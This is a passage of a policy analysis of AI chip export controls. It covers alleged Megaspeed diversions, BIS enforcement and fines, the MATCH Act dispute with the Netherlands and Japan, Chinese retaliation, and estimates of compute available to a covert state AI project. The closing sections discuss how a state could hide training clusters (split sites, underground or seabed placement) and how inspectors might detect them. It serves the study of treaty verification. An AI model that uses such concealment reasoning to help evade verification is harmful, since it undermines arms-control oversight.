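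The New York Times alleges that large shipments of Nvidia chips continued to reach a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed for eight months after the June listing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has argued the Commerce Department permitted it to supply the company. Nvidia also said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls and that Huang left in August 2025.

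Megaspeed became a political issue in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who is not a relative. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang and more than two years after BIS's visit to Malaysia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had wanted the company on the list for months. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the listing to avoid a "blow up" with China.

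The main allegation is that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, which would have been illegal. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers wasn't necessarily illegal before November 2026, though it could have been if Megaspeed had bought the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. An inspector who found every chip still in Malaysia would have strong evidence that none had been smuggled. To judge whether the rentals were legal, the inspector would need Megaspeed's contracts, its payment records and the names of the people giving it instructions.

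### What BIS has to work with

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had 25 of these officers abroad in 2026. If it had the same number in fiscal 2025, each did about 65 checks on average, or a little more than one a week. They have to cover every controlled export, including aircraft parts and laboratory instruments as well as chips and chipmaking machines.

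The White House has asked Congress for much more money. The table combines figures from Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, its *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* and its article on the budget request.

| | Current level in 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | More than 65 |

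The budget request would pay for 290 new special agents, along with 57 analysts and 38 engineers who could serve as expert witnesses. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. At the current pace, 65 officers could do about 4,200 checks a year if host governments let them in. But training would take time, and Congress had not finished its spending bills by early December.

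BIS has also had trouble keeping staff. Miller & Chevalier (2026) link slower licensing and less contact with companies to high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The new remote-access rule will add to the staff's workload by requiring them to review licence applications from data centres and monthly reports on chips sent to five countries.

### Fines for toolmakers

The largest penalty against a toolmaker was for Applied Materials' sales to SMIC. The company makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. According to a BIS order, it sent or tried to send parts of these machines to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary on 56 occasions between November 2020 and July 2022. BIS had warned the company by letter that it needed a licence. According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS claims that Applied Materials responded by speeding up plans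 to move part of the manufacturing to South Korea. The company partly built the machines in the United States and shipped them to South Korea, where its subsidiary finished assembling them. The American equipment still needed a licence despite the final assembly abroad.

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments of machines to SMIC, which BIS (2026) called the second-highest penalty in its history. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the machines' value of about $126 million. It came more than five years after the first shipment and more than three and a half years after the last, and it did not recover the machines from SMIC. BIS normally has five years to bring such a case, and one of its senior officials has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten.

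The $252 million fine is small compared with the trade it was meant to discourage. Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, which is more than the fine every three days. SemiAnalysis reported that Applied Materials had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT alone. It is fairer to compare the fine with the profit on the illegal sales. If a toolmaker makes a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of illegal sales and a fine would cost it two dollars, breaking the rules pays on average unless the chance of a fine is above one in four. Lawyers' fees, damaged reputations and the risk of prosecution make violations less attractive, especially for executives who might go to prison.

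Other cases have involved software and components. In July 2025 BIS fined Cadence $95 million for supplying chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese organisations that the agency considered important to China's nuclear weapons programme. Bosch settled for $36 million after microelectronics and car software went to a listed company.

A few cases account for most of the apparent surge in enforcement. BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and Cadence paid 88 per cent of it. The Applied Materials fine made up nearly all of the $258 million imposed in the first six and a half months of the next fiscal year. BIS has shown that it can punish a large company with American offices and good records, but a small trading firm in a third country may have neither and can disappear long before a case is ready.

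### Repairs and conversations

Technical advice is harder to police than shipped goods. Goods have to cross a border, usually with a declared value and a named recipient. Customs officers can open the crate, and inspectors can look for the contents years later. If an engineer explains over the phone why a scanner is misplacing its patterns, customs officers have nothing to inspect, and no government can take the knowledge back once the fab's engineers understand it.

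Official servicing is still fairly easy to police because toolmakers, for their own purposes, record where their engineers travel, which machines they connect to remotely and which customers receive software codes. If Congress bans servicing at SMIC, an investigator could compare a toolmaker's travel bookings with its customer list. Remote work may leave a better record than a visit if the engineer has to log in through the company's system.

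Unofficial help is much harder to detect. A former ASML engineer may work for a Chinese repair firm, or a current one may answer a friend's question on a private phone. To prove that a US person broke the rules, an investigator would have to show who gave the advice, which fab it was for and whether that fab made advanced chips. Under the deemed-export rule, the investigator would also have to show that the information was controlled and not already published. Few people outside the conversation would know all this, so a case would probably depend on a whistleblower, intercepted messages or a search of someone's devices.

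The House Select Committee has proposed that BIS presume violations at advanced Chinese fabs, which would reduce the burden of proof. Investigators would only have to show that a foreign engineer worked there without a licence, not that a particular machine had arrived illegally, but they would still have to find out about the work. A servicing ban is therefore likely to be much more effective against the toolmakers than against their former employees.

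## Will allied governments enforce the same rules?

A country that bans a sale on its own mostly hurts its own companies if a foreign rival makes the same product. The House Select Committee's sales figures fit this pattern, since restricted Chinese companies bought less from American toolmakers after 2022 and much more from ASML and Tokyo Electron. But a fab needs machines for every step, so a country that controls nearly all the supply for one step can do great damage on its own. The Dutch government could stop almost all sales of new immersion scanners alone, but the American government can't do the same with etchers because Japanese and Chinese companies also make them.

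### Which countries matter

The Netherlands and Japan matter most for chipmaking machines. Japan, which joined the controls in 2023, has Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen Holdings, the leading maker of machines that clean wafers (The Japan Times, 2023). Both countries also have a lot of trade at stake. Chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and America's third largest, according to Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the MATCH Act in the House (quoted in Hamamoto, *What Is the MATCH Act?*, 2026).

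The important foundries are in Taiwan and South Korea, where companies have mostly followed American rules quickly. Chipmakers in both places suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule of November 2026, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. South Korea has a further reason to cooperate, since Samsung and SK Hynix own memory fabs in China and need American permission to bring in equipment. Restrictions by one government achieve the least in research, because students and scientists can go to so many other countries.

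### Three sets of rules on servicing

The main difference is that Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines at advanced Chinese fabs, even machines their governments would no longer let them sell, according to ChinaTalk.

| | Selling advanced machines to China | Servicing machines at advanced Chinese fabs | Last tightened equipment controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Licence needed, usually refused | Forbidden without a licence | December 2024 |
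| Netherlands | Licence needed | Allowed, with a licence for the best immersion scanners | April 2025 |
| Japan | Licence needed, as for every other destination | Allowed | May 2025 |

Japan's controls apply to every destination because its government didn't want to single out China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, said in 2023 that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind", according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Japanese law is looser on resale than American law, which still applies when a foreign buyer resells a machine to a third country. If a Japanese company exports a machine under licence, the buyer can generally resell it to a third country without asking the Japanese government again, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*.

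Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also benefit from an American exemption. When BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) to foreign-built chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, because their own governments could control exports of the machines. BIS therefore already has much of the rule it would need against ASML but has chosen not to apply it. Hamamoto notes that the House version of the MATCH Act lists withdrawing this exemption as one way to act against an ally that doesn't comply.

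### The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act

Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June 2026 to lobby Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. He told Bloomberg after the meetings that the Netherlands also wanted to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but only "on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still "pretty confident" of a workable agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Premier Hopes to Prevent More US Export Curbs on ASML* (2026).

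The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, as it moved towards inclusion in the defence package. The foreign ministry objected mainly to the bill's extraterritorial reach, arguing that each state is responsible for its own export controls, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*. Sjoerdsma then told parliament that the Netherlands would "not simply be told what to do" and that he would ask the American administration not to enforce the Act if Congress passed it, Bakolia reports.

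The next day Jetten called the bill disproportionate and unacceptable. He said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to ANP's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*, his government wanted to separate the bill from the defence budget, which it saw no chance of Congress rejecting. By 4 December the negotiators had included it anyway, and the summit may come too late to change the text.

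That makes Sjoerdsma's request more important. The request also has a better chance than it seems to, because under the Senate text officials could hold off by not certifying that an ally has failed to comply. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the bare minimum in at least one unclear area, the supply of lasers for ASML's machines.

Jetten said he was working with "the European Commission, the French, the Germans", according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss makes ASML's lenses and mirrors. France backs the Dutch, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Global Times' *US' policy recklessness to stifle Europe's interests*. Amuse on X writes that the European Union joined the objections three days after Jetten announced his plan for the summit.

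Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands and the EU would consider countermeasures, but he didn't name any. The EU could extend its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, to cover other laws. The statute has a poor record, though. Many large European companies left Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018, because they feared losing American customers and access to American banks more than a European fine.

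### Japan's silence

Although the bill would restrict Tokyo Electron as well as ASML, Japan's government had apparently taken no public position on it by early December.

Japan has reasons to be careful. In 2024 the United States was pressing Japan and the Netherlands to limit repairs of restricted machines in China, and China threatened Japan with retaliation, according to Fortune (2024). Domino Theory attributes Japan's avoidance of confrontation over export controls to its dependence on Chinese supplies, citing a Nikkei survey in which nearly 40 per cent of companies in Japan relied on China for more than four-fifths of their inputs.

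China has since put pressure on Japan over other matters. On 29 June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 others under closer scrutiny. China cited Japan's "re-militarization" as the reason, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). The banned goods include rare earths, and China had already announced measures in January and February, according to a press-conference transcript from Japan's trade ministry, METI (2026).

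In September China began requiring deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, from Japan. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the deposits were a provisional step in an anti-dumping investigation. Neither measure was formally a response to chip controls. Japan might decide that it now has less to lose by siding with Washington, but China could still add many more companies to its lists.

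### Have allies already accepted American control?

Supporters of the Act can reply that the Netherlands has yielded to American pressure before. In 2019 the Dutch kept an EUV machine from SMIC, although it contained too little American content for Washington to block the export directly. Amuse on X recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

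In October 2023 the United States, without waiting for the Dutch, restricted two older ASML scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences in both countries. Less than a year later the Dutch government took over the licensing and copied the American wording on lithography into its own rules, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. ChinaTalk adds that both allies have tacitly let Washington use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to stop smugglers moving banned machines through other countries.

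This record suggests that the Dutch would eventually accept tighter limits on sales, but perhaps not on servicing. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* reports that Rutte's government departed from American policy several times, but only over how much maintenance and repair ASML could do in China. The MATCH Act therefore requires the most on servicing, where the Dutch have resisted longest. They might compromise by refusing some service licences and granting others, since they prefer to judge cases individually, but the House text directs officials not to accept weaker allied rules.

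### What the FDPR could do to ASML

If the Dutch refused to align and Washington enforced the Act, BIS would deny ASML licences to supply or service the designated Chinese fabs. Under the House version, BIS would also write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the controls and penalties, according to Hamamoto.

ASML would probably obey US export controls. It employs many people in the United States, sells machines to American chipmakers and gets the light sources for its EUV machines from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. The Dutch government could protest on the company's behalf, but it couldn't replace those light sources.

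If ASML defied the order, the United States could fine it, seize assets or cut it off from American technology, as ChinaTalk explains. A fine is the most credible of these threats. A cutoff would stop ASML from finishing new EUV machines, and Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant all depend on ASML for lithography. TSMC also makes Nvidia's processors, so a long cutoff would damage the American lead in AI that the Act is supposed to protect. Officials can threaten a cutoff mainly because they expect ASML to give in first.

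Even if ASML gave in, the United States would still be harmed, though less, because foreign toolmakers would have more reason to design machines without American parts. Doing so would take years, because the Act would cover a machine with any controlled American content, or one made directly from American technology. Ordinary rules usually require an American licence only when American content exceeds 25 per cent of a foreign product's value.

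### What ASML would lose

ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, with about a fifth, or roughly €9 billion, coming from China. The 14 to 15 per cent revenue loss that its finance chief associated with a full servicing ban would be €6.2 billion to €6.8 billion a year. He expected operating income to fall by a slightly larger percentage, which implies that the lost business is more profitable than ASML's average.

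The company can bear this loss more easily than it could a year earlier. In 2025 it earned about €10.8 billion in China and €22 billion elsewhere, based on figures from IO+. In 2026 its sales outside China should be about €36 billion. China's share of its machine sales has varied, from 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 23 per cent in the third.

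Bakolia reports that ASML can't keep up with demand, so it might sell some of the scanners meant for China to other customers. It couldn't redirect its service work, because the machines that need it are in China. Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, so Japan could lose proportionally more than the Netherlands.

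### The Siberian pipeline

The United States tried to control European companies in a similar way in 1982. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. The licensed firms included Alsthom in France and John Brown in Britain, which were making turbines to General Electric's designs.

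European governments told their companies to carry on. A court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the embargo. The United States cut some of the European firms off from American goods, but they kept delivering, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

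Much as it does under the FDPR, Washington claimed that it could control a foreign product because of the American technology behind it. European governments also thought the policy was inconsistent, since Reagan had resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 while asking them to give up a pipeline. IO+ reports a similar complaint about the MATCH Act, that Nvidia can still sell AI chips to China. That complaint is somewhat weaker now, because Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling H200s there, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less powerful chips in the region over the previous three months, according to Eastland.

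ChinaTalk uses the pipeline as a warning but points out differences. Reagan hardly consulted his allies, whereas the United States has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese over chip equipment for years. Western Europe also considered Soviet gas vital to its energy supply, while a ban on chipmaking equipment threatens particular companies. Jetten would dispute the last point, since he describes lithography as one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe.

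Alsthom had a licence to make key turbine parts itself, so a French order to deliver was enough to keep the work going. ASML needs a steady supply of American components, and the US could cut those off if the Dutch government ordered it to keep servicing Chinese fabs. Reagan could also withdraw his own sanctions, but a president who wanted to end the MATCH Act's controls would have to use the exceptions in the law or ask Congress to change it.

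### How China could retaliate

In April, days after the House committee approved the Act, China's commerce ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies (Zhong, *China vows to protect Chinese companies against US export control bills*, 2026). China's strongest means of retaliation is probably its control of critical minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates reported in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese limits on these and other minerals helped persuade Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

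Many of the measures on both sides are now on hold, for only a few weeks more.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | End of current period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| China's stricter checks on graphite for the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| China's additional rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
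| US–China trade truce | In force | 10 January 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule | Longer suspension announced in September; legal status unclear | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force | No end date |

Exporters still need Chinese licences for the minerals despite these suspensions, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A ban aimed only at the United States has the same weakness as an American ban without allies, because a dealer in a third country could buy gallium and resell it. In its 2024 notice, China therefore threatened foreign resellers with legal action, a form of extraterritorial control of its own.

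China recently retaliated against the Netherlands. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. China's blocking rules could also allow a Chinese fab to sue ASML for obeying an American law.

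ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might respond less harshly to an act of Congress than to a decision by Trump, because he could say that the matter was outside his control, but acknowledges that Beijing might not care about the difference. China will have to decide soon whether to renew its suspensions, and could let them lapse in January. If Trump signed the Act in late December, allies would have until May 2027 to comply under a 150-day deadline, or until August under a 240-day one. The Dutch and Japanese governments would therefore probably see how China was retaliating against the United States before they had to choose whether to comply.

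## How much computing could a covert state project have?

A government that wanted to train a large model in secret would start with the chips it could already reach, while the three controls mainly affect chips it doesn't have yet. Whether they would limit such a project therefore depends on how many chips it needs. China would probably need only a small fraction of its present stock. A state with few chips would have to get them from abroad, so denying it chips would hinder it much more.

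### Chips without a known owner

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how many AI chips could be hidden worldwide. Their figures come from *AI Chip Owners*, a database compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The database covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and assigns them to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

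By this count, the world had produced 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of them owned by companies the database names. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers, whom the database groups together, and 3.4 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

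The figure of one million is a judgement. It was not calculated by subtraction, and the underlying figures are too uncertain to give a precise number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million for Google's own chips, and the difference between those two estimates is more than one million.

The "chips" also appear to be H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI reports its totals in that unit. A million H100 equivalents could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or nearly 7 million of its weaker H20s. An inspector who assumed the figure meant a million physical chips might therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how many to look for.

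The count leaves out chips from Chinese designers such as Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head, which together amount to roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents. It is also out of date, since the ownership figures stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during that year, and production has kept growing since.

The largest weakness is that an owner's name doesn't show where a chip is or what it is used for. Researchers had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. The million is a useful ceiling for a covert project if inspectors already watch every chip with a known owner, as they would under the draft treaty. Without such an agreement, a government can use any chips whose owners it can command.

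### China's stock

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a more useful starting point for China. It adds up the chips from each source, in H100 equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought lawfully from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
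| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of 2.8 million is about an eighth of the world total. A companion article in ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached the same figure. The two analysts compared their results only afterwards, but the second warned that both might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

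Excluding rented chips, which the government couldn't easily commandeer, China has about 1.8 million chips inside the country. According to an official Chinese speech, national AI capacity was 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to the 1.8 million figure, although the government's method is unknown.

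Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One part of the estimate starts from chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each might sell. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent. Its middle figure of about a quarter is a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Using 660,000 smuggled chips instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 would put China's total at just over 3 million.

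Commandeering private data centres would not add to these totals, but it would give the government access to chips that companies had bought for themselves. Cloud customers would notice if a provider suddenly lost much of its capacity, but they might not notice if the government took over a cluster that a company used only for its own research. The building would look the same from outside, so the government would have to hide the project but not the data centre.

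Not all of the 1.8 million would suit a large training run. The lawful purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, which compute slowly but have fast memory, so they are better at running finished models than at training new ones. The Chinese chips come from about ten companies with different software, so they are hard to combine in one run. ChinaTalk also doubts that all the Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

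### What a hidden cluster could train

The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete four amounts of training. It assumes that each chip runs at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are outside estimates, because leading developers rarely publish such numbers. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used more computing than either model.

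| Training run | Operations | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The draft treaty's limit | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 87 days | 9 days | 21 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 19 months | 58 days | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat a leading 2025 training run in about five months. It would account for less than 6 per cent of the AI computing inside China. Controls on chip maintenance, foundry access and research ties would not remove those chips in time to prevent the run.

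The final training run, however, is only part of the computing a project needs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, nearly as many as there were in all of China. About half of its computing that year went to serving customers. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A secret project that had to discover its own methods might need several times the computing of the final run. A government could reduce the computing it had to hide by letting companies do the experiments openly, or by copying published methods, and keeping only the last stage secret.

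A state with almost no AI chips would depend on smuggling, but a single successful scheme that diverted 100,000 H100 equivalents could supply a large secret project. Epoch AI lists two alleged schemes larger than that. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia later catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves that 100,000 chips reached China, let alone a single buyer there.

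### Finding an undeclared cluster

Two studies on verifying an AI agreement favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there, as they would under the draft treaty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors then check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips until the end of the chips' lives.

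Random checks can work with small samples. Suppose a state declares 1.8 million chips and secretly moves 100,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 53 chips chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the state moved only 5,000, they would have to ask for about 1,100 for the same chance. But no sample can include a chip that the state never declared, so the main gap is chips that smugglers brought in before inspections began.

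Governments would have to look for the building to find a covert cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually detect a cluster of 10,000 H100s if its owner makes no effort to hide it. Such a cluster draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a tower looks out of place on a small building.

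A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their threshold of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may find sites the program would miss, but deliberate concealment may also make sites harder to find, and the paper doesn't rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000.

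A state could also divide the project among several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If slower connections made the run take 30 per cent longer, their illustrative figure, it would last about 190 days instead of 145. That delay would hardly deter a government, but each site would need its own guards and technicians, and workers would have to lay the links between sites.

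Baker and colleagues trust people more than satellite images to reveal a covert project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254, without counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Any of these people might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. Hiding a site well also takes specialists. Few companies know how to put a data centre under water, for example, so the contractor's staff would be additional witnesses. The number of people involved may fall as AI takes over more of the programming, which would weaken this method.

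The need for repairs makes some hiding places impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle conceal 100,000 H100 equivalents on the seabed once they were running. The main obstacle is the hands-on maintenance that large training runs still need. There is also a good chance that satellite images would reveal the fabrication yard or the ships laying cables. Mines and underground halls are much easier for technicians to reach, and a government can disguise the digging as ordinary construction.

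### When an old stock falls short

Suppose all new supplies stop, and a government still wants its secret project to match the largest training runs elsewhere. The time until its stock is too small is

*t* = ln(*S* / *R*) / ln *g*

where *S* is the number of chips it can use, *R* is the number that a leading run needs today, and *g* is the factor by which that need grows each year. At 150,000 H100s, a run of the Grok 4 kind takes a little under 100 days, so that serves here as today's requirement.

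OpenAI's total computing roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year according to Epoch AI. Neither figure measures the growth of individual training runs, but together they give a plausible range for it. The last column of the table covers the case where the need grows fourfold a year and the state also misses the threefold yearly gain from better training methods assumed earlier. To keep up, the state would need twelve times as many chips each year as the year before.

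| Chips the project can use | Need grows 2.5 times a year | Need grows 4 times a year | Need grows 4 times, and no access to better methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 million | 25 months | 16 months | 9 months |
| 1.8 million | 33 months | 22 months | 12 months |

With fourfold growth, doubling the stock gains only six months, so the wide disagreement over smuggled chips matters less here than it first appears. Wear matters even less. Losing 2.7 per cent of a million chips each year, the rate in the earlier example with repairs, would bring the date forward by about ten days.

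Losing better methods entirely is an extreme case, because most methods become public. With the six-month delay considered earlier, a million chips would keep the government level with the leader for about a year instead of 16 months. In either case, the government could still run large models after that.

Better training methods reduce the computing a covert project needs to reach a fixed level of ability. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fourteenth of what Grok 4 is thought to have required. If better methods kept cutting the computing needed to a third each year, then after about two and a half years the same cluster could train an equally able model in 100 days. A cluster of 1,000, which would need no more cooling than a hotel, could do so after about four and a half years.

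### What a refused request reveals

These controls may do more to help detect a covert project than to limit its supply of chips, because a project that needs something from abroad has to ask for it. Under the foundry rules, an unfamiliar designer who orders large 7 nm chips has to explain who it is. A request for a scanner part shows that somebody has a scanner, and the machine's serial number may show where it was supposed to be. A recruiter who approaches engineers with an unusual skill reveals which problem the employer is trying to solve. Even a refused request informs the supplier's government, provided that the supplier reports it and an analyst connects it with other evidence.

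Restrictions also make some ordinary trade look suspicious. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. If China could have bought the servers freely, nobody would have had much reason to disguise the shipments, and the seller would have known the buyer's name.

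A project with few foreign dealings gives investigators less to find. Suppose it needs 20 dealings with foreigners, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes the project is 64 per cent. If domestic suppliers reduce the number of foreign dealings to five, the chance falls to 23 per cent. A government that expects refusals may also stop asking foreigners for help, even when asking would be useful, because the requests would reveal information about the project.

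Denying a state newer chips can make a secret computing site slightly easier to find by satellite. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. A site using chips two years newer would therefore need about two-fifths as much power for the same work. A state that has to use older chips needs a larger site with more cooling, which is easier to find. The controls help less with detection as the state's domestic chips become more efficient.

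Foreign records are already less useful for tracking China's own chips. Epoch AI can assign most American chips to named companies, but assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. ChinaTalk could estimate domestic production partly because several Chinese designers publish sales figures or plan to sell shares to the public. The Chinese government could order these designers to stop publishing, but it would be harder to make Nvidia hide its sales from American investors. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by advertised speed. As a result, a growing part of the computing stock a secret project could use has no foreign seller who could identify the buyer.
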